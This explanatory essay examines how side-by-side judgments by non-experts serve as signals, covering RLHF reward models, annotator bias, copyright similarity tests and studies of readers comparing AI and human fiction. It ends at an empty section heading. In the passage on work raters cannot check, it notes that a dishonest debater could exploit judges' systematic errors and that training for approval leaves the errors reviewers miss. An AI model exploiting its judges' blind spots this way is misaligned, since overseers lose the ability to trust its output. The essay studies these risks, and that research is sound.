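# Lay side-by-side judgment as an oversight signal, and when it fails

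## How a choice between two items becomes a verdict or a training signal

Side-by-side judgment, or pairwise comparison, means showing a person two items together and asking them to decide which is better, which is true, or whether one copies the other. Psychologists have measured preferences this way since the 1920s. American courts use it when they ask a jury whether one song copies another, and AI developers use it to train the language models behind chatbots. The person deciding often has no special knowledge of the subject, yet the decision can settle a lawsuit or shape what a model writes for all its users.

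In a copyright trial, a juror with no musical training might hear two songs, a recent hit and an older recording whose writer alleges copying. The legal issue is whether the hit took enough protected expression from the older song, which lawyers call substantial similarity. The juror hears the shared tempo, similar drums, the same style of singing, and perhaps a borrowed melody all at once.

An annotator, someone a company pays to compare model outputs, has a shorter task. The screen shows a question about tax law and two answers. One answer is brief and correct, and the other is longer, tidier and friendlier but misstates a deadline halfway down. The annotator clicks on one and goes on to the next pair.

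In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, staged such debates over detective stories and analysed the verdicts of 369 people. Each participant read one debate of six speeches, three for each suspect, without having read the story, and then named the culprit. A correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus. In some versions one debater's speeches used technical or legalistic language that added no evidence.

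All of these people are lay judges, meaning that they lack expert knowledge of the matter they are judging, though they may be experts in something else. Each judgment should detect a target property, which here is copying of protected expression, correctness of the tax answer, or guilt of the suspect. The items also have surface features, such as tempo, layout or jargon, which anyone can perceive and which can vary while the target property stays the same. Researchers can count the wrong verdicts on the detective stories because the stories have solutions. There is no equivalent for songs, and US courts even measure similarity by the reaction of a hypothetical non-expert, the "ordinary observer".

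What counts as a surface feature depends on what the judgment is for. Lambert (2025) asks readers of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* which of two chatbot poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. Tone and rhythm matter a lot to that choice, but they are irrelevant in a reply about a tax deadline. Surface features can also be useful clues. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that people can judge an expert's trustworthiness from tone, confidence or crispness without being experts themselves.

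### From choices to scores

A jury combines its members' judgments by discussion and a vote to reach one verdict in one dispute. In US federal civil trials, which include copyright trials, the jury has at least six members and must be unanimous unless the parties agree otherwise. Training a model takes many thousands of decisions by different people about different pairs, and the training software requires a number for each item rather than a list of which item won each comparison.

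The usual way to get that number is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) lists among the classical models of paired comparison, alongside the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's of 1927. It assumes that every item has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one item beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

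P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If the two scores are equal, the exponential is 1 and the formula gives 1/2, meaning judges split evenly. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. In practice, analysts run the formula backwards. If 73 out of 100 judges picked A, they infer a gap of ln(73/27), or about 1.

The model can also predict the results of comparisons that nobody made. If A scores 1 point higher than B and B scores 1 point higher than C, A should beat C 88% of the time. These predictions assume that preferences are transitive, that a single score captures them, and that each comparison is independent of who made it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists these assumptions and describes them as often violated in practice. The single-score assumption matters most for lay judgment. Accuracy and friendliness count toward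 the same score, so a friendly enough answer can make up for a factual mistake, and the judges' choices determine how much friendliness that takes.

### From scores to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores to train a model. The standard example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its text-predicting model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process in detail. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, and gave them written instructions, so they were trained in the labeling task but not necessarily expert in the subjects of the prompts. The contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers so that it would respond to requests at all.

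Contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which is quicker than judging pairs one by one. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

OpenAI used the pairs to fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. Each pair adds a penalty of −ln P(chosen beats rejected), where P comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. The penalty is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen answer 1 point below. Software adjusts the network to make the total penalty over all the pairs as low as possible. Reward models fitted this way predicted people's choices fairly well. When Ouyang and colleagues fitted them on the choices of four fifths of the contractors and tested them on the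 rest, the predictions were right 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

(That agreement rate is easy to misread as a score gap of 1. Two judges who each pick A with probability 0.73 agree on only 61% of occasions. If every pair had the same gap, 73% agreement would need one of about 1.6.)

In the last stage, the language model, now called the policy, is trained against the reward model. The policy writes answers to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, proximal policy optimization, adjusts the policy to produce answers that score higher. No contractor judges these answers. A penalty grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, because too much training against the reward model can raise the scores without improving the answers.

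Adding the same constant to every score in the formula changes no probability, so the comparisons determine only how far apart answers are, not how good any of them is. For the same reason, a pair of wrong answers still produces a winner. Lambert points out that the "chosen" answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

How lay judges' mistakes affect a score depends on whether the mistakes tend in the same direction. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) defines random error as variation with no consistent direction, and systematic error as a consistent and predictable departure from what the labels should measure. An annotator who misreads a sentence adds random error, but if most annotators mistake length for thoroughness, the error is systematic.

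Adding judges to a majority vote reduces random error, but it makes a wrong verdict more likely when most people are misled in the same way. Suppose each judge picks the right item 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of 11 judges is then right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if a surface feature of one pair misleads people, so that each judge has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time.

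Much smaller biases survive in the same way. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize, so far without direct evidence, that annotators under sustained strain come to favor emotionally validating answers. In their Bradley-Terry example, 20% of the annotations come from people under such strain, which makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. The overall shift is 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 points, so a pair that should split 50–50 splits 53–47. A reward model that fits this split exactly scores the validating answer ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12, higher than an equally good rival. Sampling noise of about 5 points would hide the shift in 100 independent choices, but with 10,000 the noise falls to half a point and the bias looks like a firmly established preference.

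Shared working conditions cause a separate problem by making annotators' judgments correlate. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and judgments within a group correlate at 0.1, the standard formula for clustered samples gives them the statistical weight of about 48 independent people. This makes the 3-point shift harder to estimate but does not enlarge it. All of these figures are illustrative, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators. For AI judges, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on one benchmark within panels built from a single model family, Qwen3. Such a panel is barely better than one judge. People presumably vary more, but how much more is unknown.

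Checking whether annotators agree does not rule out systematic error, since people who share a bias agree with each other. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes noise, which an overseer can overcome with enough repeated sampling, from systematic error, which requires asking different questions.

### Choosing, rating and matching

Three tasks make different demands on a lay judge, though discussions of human feedback often conflate them. Annotators and debate judges choose the better of two items, jurors decide whether two items are alike, and other judges rate one item alone. InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers and also scored individual answers for overall quality from 1 to 7.

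Asking raters to choose between two items removes the disagreement that comes from some raters scoring more harshly than others. A harsh judge and a lenient one may give the same essay a 3 and a 6, yet both prefer it to the same alternative. The drawback is the missing zero point described above. A rating is meant to place an item on an absolute scale, but each rater uses their own version of that scale, and a rater who sees only one answer has no second answer to show what the first left out.

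Judging likeness doesn't produce a winner. Resemblance holds in both directions, so there is no ranking for Bradley-Terry to recover, and the court instead needs a threshold for how much likeness is too much. When people choose between two items, a surface feature can sway them only if the items differ in it, so a preference for longer answers has no effect when both answers are the same length. But when people judge likeness, surface features that the items share can mislead them, such as a tempo or a drum sound that makes two independently written songs seem related.

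A dataset's format does not always show whether people compared answers or rated them one at a time. Lambert describes five-point scales that run from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which look like ratings but record a comparison. Lambert also describes preference pairs that developers assemble afterwards by matching the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one, so people may never have seen the two together. Some of the experiments that critics cite against human feedback asked people to mark a single answer as right or wrong. Those results are relevant to side-by-side judgment, but applying them to it requires an argument, because a person who accepts a polished wrong answer in isolation might reject it beside a correct one, or might find it more impressive by contrast.

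### Work that raters cannot check

This has become more urgent because models increasingly produce work that their human raters cannot check. In AISI's example, a model may write code for people who cannot tell by reading it whether it will run. Lambert explains that where a computer can test the answer, developers now often train on the test result instead. Human choice is left to cover much of what no program can verify. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, find human judgment at every stage of training, from curating data to auditing finished systems, even as those systems increasingly operate beyond unaided human expertise. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes the human at the end of the chain as fast becoming the weak link. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed experiments that seemed to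 show people successfully overseeing stronger models. They concluded that the evaluators had probably benefited from knowledge the models lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. Debate between equally capable systems is also vulnerable. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, note from earlier theoretical work that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a similar concern about AI systems that do safety research, where people's judgment of whether a result is correct can be systematically flawed. Training for approval on such tasks tends to leave behind the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

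## The view that ordinary perception is itself the standard

A lay judgment can be mistaken only if there was something to get right. An annotator who prefers the tax answer with the wrong deadline has made a mistake that can be checked against the tax code, but one who prefers one goldfish poem to another may simply like it more. American courts have long treated the look of silverware and the appeal of popular songs somewhat like the poem. On this view, some laws protect the effect that a design or a tune has on ordinary people, so their reaction is the fact in dispute.

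The case for the view is largely economic. A songwriter earns money because listeners enjoy the songs. A rival who copies the part they enjoy can take some of that money, but copying an inner harmony that only a musicologist would notice takes little or none. So if listeners hear no resemblance, they have not missed any harm. The same reasoning covers products that exist to please. If a phone company wants the ringtone its customers like best, their preference decides the matter, even if a composer insists that the losing ringtone is the better piece of music.

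Where this reasoning holds, the property being judged is the audience's response itself, so surface features are not a source of error. Tempo, tone and polish matter exactly as much as they move the audience, and a bias that everyone shares is just a common taste. The audience's response cannot be wrong, but individual judges can still err if they don't pay attention or are unlike the audience they represent. Most problems with the view come from differences between the audience's response and the one a court or survey actually collects.

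### Silverware and popular songs

In *Gorham v. White* (1871), the US Supreme Court considered whether two patterns for fork and spoon handles infringed an earlier design patent. The trial judge had asked how the handles would look to someone in the trade who examined them side by side, and had found them different. The Supreme Court reversed. The majority reasoned that an expert can always tell two designs apart, so a test based on expert judgment would leave a design patent with nothing to protect. It instead based the test on an ordinary observer who pays as much attention as a purchaser usually does. If the resemblance would lead that person to buy one design thinking it was the other, the later design infringes.

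Experts are worse judges under this test because they notice differences that ordinary buyers miss. But the Court's evidence of what buyers would see came from witnesses, most of them from the trade, who testified that buyers would be likely to confuse the patterns. The Court had no evidence from a sample of ordinary buyers.

*Arnstein v. Porter* (1946) applied similar reasoning to music. The songwriter Ira Arnstein accused Cole Porter of copying several hits, including "Begin the Beguine" and "Night and Day", from Arnstein's compositions. The trial judge dismissed the case without a trial. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, sent it back for a jury trial and divided the jury's work into two steps.

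The jury first decides copying in fact, which means whether Porter borrowed from Arnstein or wrote the songs independently. Arnstein could offer evidence that Porter had access to the earlier songs and that the two men's songs shared features unlikely to arise by chance. Experts may testify and analyze the music bar by bar, because the dispute is about how the later song came to exist. Lay listeners can be wrong about that, as they can about any other fact.

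The audience becomes the standard only at the second step, improper taking. Judge Jerome Frank wrote for the majority that the law protects a composer's interest in the money that comes from the public's approval. The jury should therefore ask whether Porter took so much of what pleases lay listeners that he took something belonging to Arnstein. Musicians could testify to help the jury judge how lay listeners would react, but their own refined impressions were irrelevant. Judge Charles Clark dissented. He saw no sense in using musical intelligence to find the copying and then deliberately setting it aside to decide whether the copying was wrongful. The jury eventually found for Porter.

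### The tests that courts use now

The Ninth Circuit, which covers Hollywood, developed its own two-part version, which grew out of *Roth Greeting Cards v. United Card Co.* (1970). The phrases on the plaintiff's cards were too common for copyright to protect individually, but the defendant had reproduced the whole combination of words, lettering and drawings. The court found the cards the same in "total concept and feel". In 1977, it made that phrase half of a general test when it decided a suit by the makers of the children's show *H.R. Pufnstuf* against McDonald's over its character Mayor McCheese.

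In the first half, the extrinsic test, the court compared specific features it could list and analyse, such as subject matter and setting, to see whether the works shared an idea. In the second half, the intrinsic test, the jury decided whether an ordinary reasonable person would find the expression of that idea similar. A plaintiff has to win on both halves. Over the next decade, courts moved more and more into the extrinsic half, until by 1990 it covered nearly everything that could be analysed and only the juror's overall impression remained in the intrinsic half. Judge Anthony Johnstone traces this history in a concurring opinion in the Ninth Circuit's *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026).

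Other federal courts use other tests. Hickey (2016), in *Reframing Similarity Analysis in Copyright*, counts at least half a dozen. To find out how often courts use each, Asay (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Copyright's Substantial Similarity Test*, coded a random sample of 1,005 judicial opinions from 1978 to 2020. The legal scholar Pamela Samuelson gives the shares in a review for the online journal Jotwell:

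| Test | How the comparison works | Share of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary observer | A lay person's overall reaction decides | 28% |
| Extrinsic/intrinsic | Analysis of specific features, then a lay person's overall impression | 24% |
| Total concept and feel | Overall impression of each work taken whole, without comparing elements one by one | 21% |
| Abstraction-filtration-comparison | The court separates the work into levels from general idea to exact detail, removes what copyright does not protect, and compares the rest | 11% |

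The shares overlap because judges often apply several tests in one opinion. Still, lay reaction plays a large part in the three most common tests.

The lay person in these opinions is often imaginary, however. Almost half of the opinions Asay studied came at summary judgment, where a judge decides that no trial is needed. In 2018 and 2019, even more came on motions to dismiss, before the parties had gathered evidence. In such cases a federal judge predicts what an ordinary observer would perceive. Judges also use expert evidence more often when deciding whether the taking was improper than when deciding whether there was copying, which is the reverse of what *Arnstein* prescribed. (Jury verdicts come without written reasons, so a sample of opinions will contain relatively few of them.)

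The choice of test may not matter much. Hickey cites an earlier count of appeals court opinions in which copyright owners won about equally often under the three main tests. One explanation is that whoever decides the case forms an intuitive impression of the two works and then states it in the terms of the test that court uses.

### Changing what the lay judge sees

Courts that accept lay perception as the standard still try to control what lay people compare. Copyright does not cover ideas, facts or stock elements, such as the saloon in a western, so a court should filter these out before it decides whether the rest is too similar. *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) shows why filtering is needed. One publisher had copied another's telephone listings, and anyone comparing them would have seen the copying. The Supreme Court still found no infringement, because names and numbers in alphabetical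 order are not original expression.

Filtering is hard to do by eye or ear. Judge Kim Wardlaw, in another concurrence in the Ninth Circuit case, quotes an Eleventh Circuit opinion that makes this point. A juror who sees that 90% of one work is copied from another would struggle to find no infringement, even when the only protectable expression is in the part the defendant did not copy.

Asay's count suggests that the issue matters in practice. Among cases in which the court reached improper taking, defendants won more than two thirds of those where the court discussed at least some of copyright's limits, while plaintiffs won two thirds of those where it mentioned none. Part of that gap probably comes from differences between the cases, since judges have more reason to discuss stock elements when the works share many of them.

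Filtering is also a concession, because it means the audience's response can settle a copyright case only within limits that the audience did not set and may not be able to hear. A stock drum pattern may please listeners as much as an original melody, and under the economic argument it should count just as much, but courts exclude it because other musicians need to use it.

Design patent law handles the problem by giving the observer more objects to compare. *Egyptian Goddess v. Swisa* (2008) concerned nail buffers. The patented one was a hollow tube with a square cross-section and pads on three of its four sides, and Swisa's had pads on all four. Someone shown only those two might well call them the same design. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, decided that the ordinary observer should be a person familiar with earlier designs, and it compared both buffers with older ones,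 including a hollow triangular buffer with a pad on each side. Compared with that buffer, the patented design stood out partly because its fourth side was bare. The court held that no reasonable jury could find infringement. It also abandoned a separate test that had required the patent owner to identify a novel feature and show that the rival had copied it, since an ordinary observer who can see the earlier designs will notice what is new without having to name it.

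In trademark law, a side-by-side comparison is sometimes the wrong test. The law aims to stop shoppers from mistaking one company's goods for another's, and shoppers often see the two brands in different stores, weeks apart. Somebody looking at both logos at once can spot differences that a shopper relying on memory would miss. In *Louis Vuitton Malletier v. Burlington Coat Factory* (2005), a dispute over handbags with similar multicolored patterns, the Second Circuit faulted the trial judge for relying on a side-by-side comparison instead of considering a shopper who sees one bag and later comes across the other. Side-by-side comparison is realistic when stores stock rival products on the same shelf.

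So the same two bags can look confusingly similar in a store and plainly different on a courtroom table. Both are lay perceptions, but only the first matters legally.

### Are jurors answering the right question?

Lemley (2010), in *Our Bizarre System for Proving Copyright Infringement*, argues that the *Arnstein* and Ninth Circuit tests have the proof exactly backwards. They bring in experts to dissect the works when the question is whether the defendant copied, although juries routinely decide what somebody did. They then rely on the ordinary observer to decide whether the defendant took anything that copyright protects, a question that requires careful dissection. Lemley would follow software cases, where courts make filtering out unprotected elements central.

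Lemley expects juries without expert guidance to find infringement too easily, because stock elements shared by two works sound like copying. *Sedlik* seems to show the opposite error. In 1989 the photographer Jeffrey Sedlik photographed Miles Davis with a finger to his lips. Sedlik had arranged Davis's fingers, hair and clothing, as well as the lighting. In 2017 the tattoo artist Kat Von D traced the photograph to make a stencil and tattooed the image on a friend's arm. Her shop advertised the result as "100% exactly the same as the reference". The jurors examined the tattoo in person and found it not substantially similar to the photograph.

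A panel of three judges upheld the verdict in January 2026, but two of them, Wardlaw and Johnstone, wrote that they would have found infringement if precedent had let them. They blamed the intrinsic test. The jury was told to compare "total concept and feel", although under the Copyright Act, copyright never extends to a concept. Wardlaw added that lay people may almost never get the same feel from a photograph and a tattoo, however much of the photograph the tattoo copies.

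Tattoo artists who filed a brief in the case attributed every difference they saw between the two works to the change of medium. This reverses the reasoning of *Gorham*, in which the Supreme Court distrusted experts because they notice too many differences. Here the artists knew which differences came from working on skin and discounted them, while the jurors may have been swayed by texture and shading that mattered little.

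Someone who holds that lay perception is the standard could reply that the tattoo does not compete with the photograph if people who look at it do not get what they get from the photograph. They could add that Sedlik had licensed one tattoo before, retroactively and for free. The greeting card case also shows that dissection can miss a protected combination of phrases when anyone may copy each phrase separately. Neither point fully answers Lemley, because copyright gives photographers control over adaptations as well as competing copies, and an expert can testify about a combination as easily as about its parts.

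The case also shows that some errors can't be corrected when a legal system treats a lay verdict as incapable of error. A defendant can appeal under the extrinsic test if jurors find infringement because two songs share stock elements, and the Ninth Circuit has reversed such verdicts. But a plaintiff has no effective appeal if jurors miss real copying, because appeals judges consider their own impression of "feel" no better than a jury's and so can't tell a wrong verdict from a right one. According to Johnstone, the court has never reversed a finding of no infringement under the intrinsic test.

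The law may soon change. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and vacated the January ruling. At the September argument, Sedlik's lawyer urged the judges to drop the intrinsic test, as Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case* reported. The Law Disrupted podcast episode *Major Change in Copyright Law?* describes a possible replacement in which judges would first rule on which elements copyright protects, and jurors would then decide only whether the defendant materially copied them. The Ninth Circuit's *Status of Pending En Banc Cases* (2026) listed no decision as of November 1.

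### Jurors are not the audience

Lemley thinks courts rely too much on lay perception, but Lee and Moshirnia, in *Is the Lay Audience Real or Fake?*, suspect that courts hardly measure it at all. Fans who hear a song on the radio may or may not notice a resemblance, whereas jurors hear the song after the plaintiff's lawyer has told them which notes to listen for, and often after an expert has isolated those notes. Lee and Moshirnia call such jurors a "litigation audience". They propose an experiment to test whether people find two works similar more often when someone has pointed out the alleged similarities, and they expect this to be the case. If the experiment confirms it, they suggest overruling *Arnstein* in favor of a test of what ordinary audiences actually perceive.

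That is a hypothesis and a plan, without results. Existing experiments on how lay people apply the similarity tests bear more on what sways their judgments than on whose perception should count.

There is some case for the litigation audience even if the hypothesis is right. People who love a song play it hundreds of times, and a resemblance they missed at first may become obvious. A lawyer's prompting may help jurors notice such a resemblance sooner, but it may also lead them to hear one that no amount of listening would have revealed. A trial gives jurors no way to tell which has happened.

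Jurors may also be the wrong people to ask. One variant Asay found is an "intended audience" test, which relies on the judgment of the people the work was made for. In *Dawson v. Hinshaw Music* (1990), a case about a choral arrangement of a spiritual, the Fourth Circuit told the trial court to consider whether the intended audience was choral directors, who choose the sheet music that choirs buy. When the buyers are experts, this test relies on expert judgment.

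Another difficulty is that how alike two things seem can depend on which one serves as the reference point, as psychological work cited by Hickey shows. Some courts measure the copied material against the plaintiff's work and others against the defendant's, so a page taken from an encyclopedia may look trivial as a share of the encyclopedia but substantial as a share of the defendant's work. Some courts also let differences between the works weigh against infringement, while others cite the old rule that a plagiarist cannot excuse the theft by pointing to what was not stolen. Hickey argues that these choices may affect outcomes more than the choice of test. If lay people give different answers under different framings, "the lay response" is not specific enough to serve as a standard until someone picks the framing.

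Annotators are in much the same position as jurors. An AI company that wants to please its users usually hires other people to compare answers, shows them two answers at a time although users see only one, and gives them written instructions that users never read.

### Trained and general readers of the same prose

Fiction is a good test of the view because pleasing readers is a large part of its purpose, and because trained readers can be compared with everyone else. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had both groups judge the same pairs of passages.

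The human passages came from 28 writers, nearly all from leading US Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in creative writing. They wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. They worked from 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage's content. In the prompted condition, three AI models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now long superseded, received the same instructions. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, training a separate copy on each author's complete works except the original of the passage the model would have to write.

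Readers then saw one human and one AI passage, unlabeled and in random order. To judge quality, they picked the better-written passage. To judge style, they also saw the real author's passage and picked whichever of the two was closer to it. Three MFA readers and 19 to 21 college-educated general readers recruited online judged each pair. No MFA reader judged a pair that included their own writing. The study collected 10,920 judgments from 28 MFA readers and 516 general readers.

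The results come as odds ratios, which are easy to misread here. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose AI with probability p, the first is p/(1 − p) and the second is (1 − p)/p, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds:

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

General readers' odds ratio of 1.82 for the quality of prompted AI therefore means odds of √1.82, or 1.35 to 1, so they chose the AI passage about 57% of the time. The table's percentages for prompted AI come from this formula. Those for fine-tuned AI are the study's own estimates, which the formula reproduces. The last column is Fleiss' kappa, which measures how much readers in a group agree, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

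| AI passages | Question | Readers | Odds ratio | Chose AI | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Quality | MFA | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
| Prompted | Quality | General | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Prompted | Style | MFA | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 |
| Prompted | Style | General | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned | Quality | MFA | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned | Quality | General | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
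| Fine-tuned | Style | MFA | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuned | Style | General | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

Before fine-tuning, MFA readers judging writing quality chose the human passage nearly three times as often as the AI one, while general readers leaned toward AI. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred AI on both questions, general readers by a wider margin. In support, Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind quiz by *The New York Times* in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

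Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing features that MFA readers disliked. An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. MFA readers were less likely to choose prompted passages that the detector rated as more machine-like, while general readers showed no such aversion. Clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect among MFA readers before fine-tuning and almost none afterwards, so other features also put these readers off.

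The agreement figures are at least as informative as the preferences. A kappa of 0.08 means that two general readers judging the quality of the same pair made the same choice about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. MFA readers agreed far more, and their kappa for quality was highest for the fine-tuned passages. They chose AI only 58% of the time in those pairs, so the kappa means that they largely agreed on which ones the AI had won.

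### Lay error or a different taste?

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) analysed the reasons that 131 lay judges and the same 28 writers gave for their choices. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organization and clarity, and often said that a passage was easier to follow. The writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. This difference need not mean that the lay judges were wrong, because being easy to follow is a good reason to enjoy a story. Writers also have a vocabulary for explaining their preferences, and a lay reader who responds to a distinctive voice may have no better word for it than "flow".

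Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that lay and expert readers differ in taste. They collected 1,471 stories and the ratings of 101 readers from five earlier studies, measured 17 features of each text, and fitted a separate statistical model of each reader's preferences. The readers fell into two clusters: one, mostly lay, gave more weight to readability, sentence structure and range of vocabulary, while the other, mostly critics and writers, gave more weight to varied themes, sentence rhythm and shifts in emotion. The models did not include readers' expertise, so the split came from the preferences alone.

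The stories also differed between those studies, which weakens the conclusion. The lay readers who preferred the AI text 58% of the time in one dataset were comparing stories by a small language model with stories by average human writers. The critics who preferred AI 2% of the time were comparing chatbot stories with stories from *The New Yorker*. Each study used essentially one kind of reader, so differences between clusters could partly reflect differences between the stories. The readers also scored stories individually, and Marco and colleagues derived the pairwise preferences from those scores. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoid both problems by having the two groups choose between the same passages, though their MFA readers came from the same small circle as the writers and may have favored the conventions they were trained in.

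Whether general readers were making errors depends on which question they were answering. There was no agreed standard for which passage was better written, so their 57% lean toward AI may be as legitimate a preference as the MFA readers' lean the other way. But when they judged which passage was closer in style to the real author, they had that author's writing in front of them. General readers split almost evenly on this question and barely agreed with each other, while the MFA readers agreed well and chose the human passage 71% of the time. That difference is hard to attribute to taste, and the trained readers probably perceived a resemblance that general readers mostly missed. General readers did have some sense of style, since they sided with the MFA readers on the fine-tuned passages, where the imitation was presumably closer.

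The low agreement on quality also makes it doubtful that general readers share a taste that could serve as the standard. A 57% majority could arise because readers have firm but opposed preferences, or because they choose almost at random with a slight lean toward smooth prose. Showing readers the same pairs again a week later could help distinguish these explanations, which a single answer per pair cannot do, because readers with firm tastes would mostly repeat their choices. If readers' tastes are firm but opposed, a model trained toward the average of their choices would suit some readers and annoy others, and it would do better to learn which reader it was writing for.

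Chakrabarty and colleagues use the general readers' choices as evidence of how AI writing could affect the market for books, a use Judge Frank would have recognized. One factor in deciding whether copying is fair use is its effect on the market for the original, and in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) a federal judge accepted in principle that AI-written books could harm authors by crowding them out. Book buyers are the right judges of that effect, and MFA readers are relevant mainly as a small group of customers. But the study measured something narrower than the market. Its readers were paid to compare short passages without knowing which ones a machine had written, while buyers choose whole books, usually with the author's name on the cover.

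## The view that lay comparison is good evidence of quality

Unlike a taste in fiction, an answer to a tax question can be wrong however many people like it. For work of this kind, lay choices are useful only as evidence of a quality that exists whether or not the judges notice it. The view that they are good evidence requires only that judges choose better work over worse more often than not, because a developer can then get a more precise answer by collecting more choices. The judges don't have to be right every time or be able to explain their choices.

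### Why a lay person might choose well

It usually takes less skill to judge work than to produce it. Most people could not program a robot to do a backflip, but they can see whether it landed one. This advantage shrinks when success depends on something outside the work. To catch a wrong deadline in a tax answer, an annotator has to know the right one or look it up, which is much of the work of writing the answer.

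Comparing two items should also be easier than scoring one, since a judge who compares has no private scale to hold steady from one item to the next. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), worked out how to build a scale from choices alone. In his model, an item makes an impression on the judge that varies from one occasion to the next, and the judge picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. The proportion of wins then reveals how far apart the two items usually seem:

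S₁ − S₂ = x · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S is the typical impression an item makes, and σ is how much that impression varies. x is the proportion of times item 1 wins, converted to standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The Bradley-Terry formula uses the same idea with a slightly different curve.

The last term, r, is the correlation between the two impressions, and it helps explain why comparing might be easier than scoring. Thurstone imagined a judge in a generous mood who sees two handwriting samples as a little better than usual. That mood would distort a score, but it mostly cancels out of a comparison. Suppose two items differ by 1 unit and each impression varies with a standard deviation of 1. If the impressions are unrelated, the judge picks the better item 76% of the time. If they correlate at 0.5, the figure rises to 84%. Contrast lowers the correlation, because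 a fine sample can make its neighbor look worse than it would alone. Thurstone thought it safe to set r to zero for complex items such as handwriting.

Later researchers often cite Thurstone for the principle that people compare more reliably than they score, but the 1927 paper derives a scale and does not test that principle. Thurstone also wrote in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that the proportions used to build the scale are proportions of similar judgments, not correct ones. If everyone finds the neater handwriting more excellent, the method will measure that impression very precisely, even if it is mistaken.

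*Peer assessment using comparative and absolute judgement* (Jones and Wheadon, 2015) provides more direct evidence that comparing works better than scoring. School students assessed each other's work without marking criteria. The results were reliable and valid when the students compared pieces of work, but neither reliable nor valid when they judged each piece separately.

A second item can also change what people pay attention to. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked students to imagine shopping for a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one (separate evaluation) offered more for the intact dictionary, $24 on average against $20. Students who saw both (joint evaluation) offered $27 for the torn one and $19 for the intact one. Few people know whether 10,000 entries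 is a lot for a music dictionary, so a student who sees only one dictionary judges it by its condition. A student who sees both can compare the numbers of entries.

In this example, people relied less on a surface feature and more on substance when they compared the options. An annotator might also overlook that a tax answer omits an exception until a second answer mentions it. But joint evaluation helps with any attribute that is hard to judge in isolation, whether or not it matters. For example, few people know how long a good tax answer should be, but they can easily see which of two answers is longer.

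The last argument for this view is that many unreliable choices can add up to a reliable ranking. Haak and Schaer (2025), in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, simulated judges ranking 1,000 texts by how slanted their wording was. The simulated judges often got close pairs wrong. Comparing every text with every other would take 499,500 choices, but 12,000 were enough for a ranking that correlated at 0.92 with the true order. In some simulations, the judges also had a consistent bias about up to a fifth of the texts. However, the simulation picked those texts at random, which is an easier test than a bias that favors every long text over every short one.

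### Experts, students and novices judge mathematics

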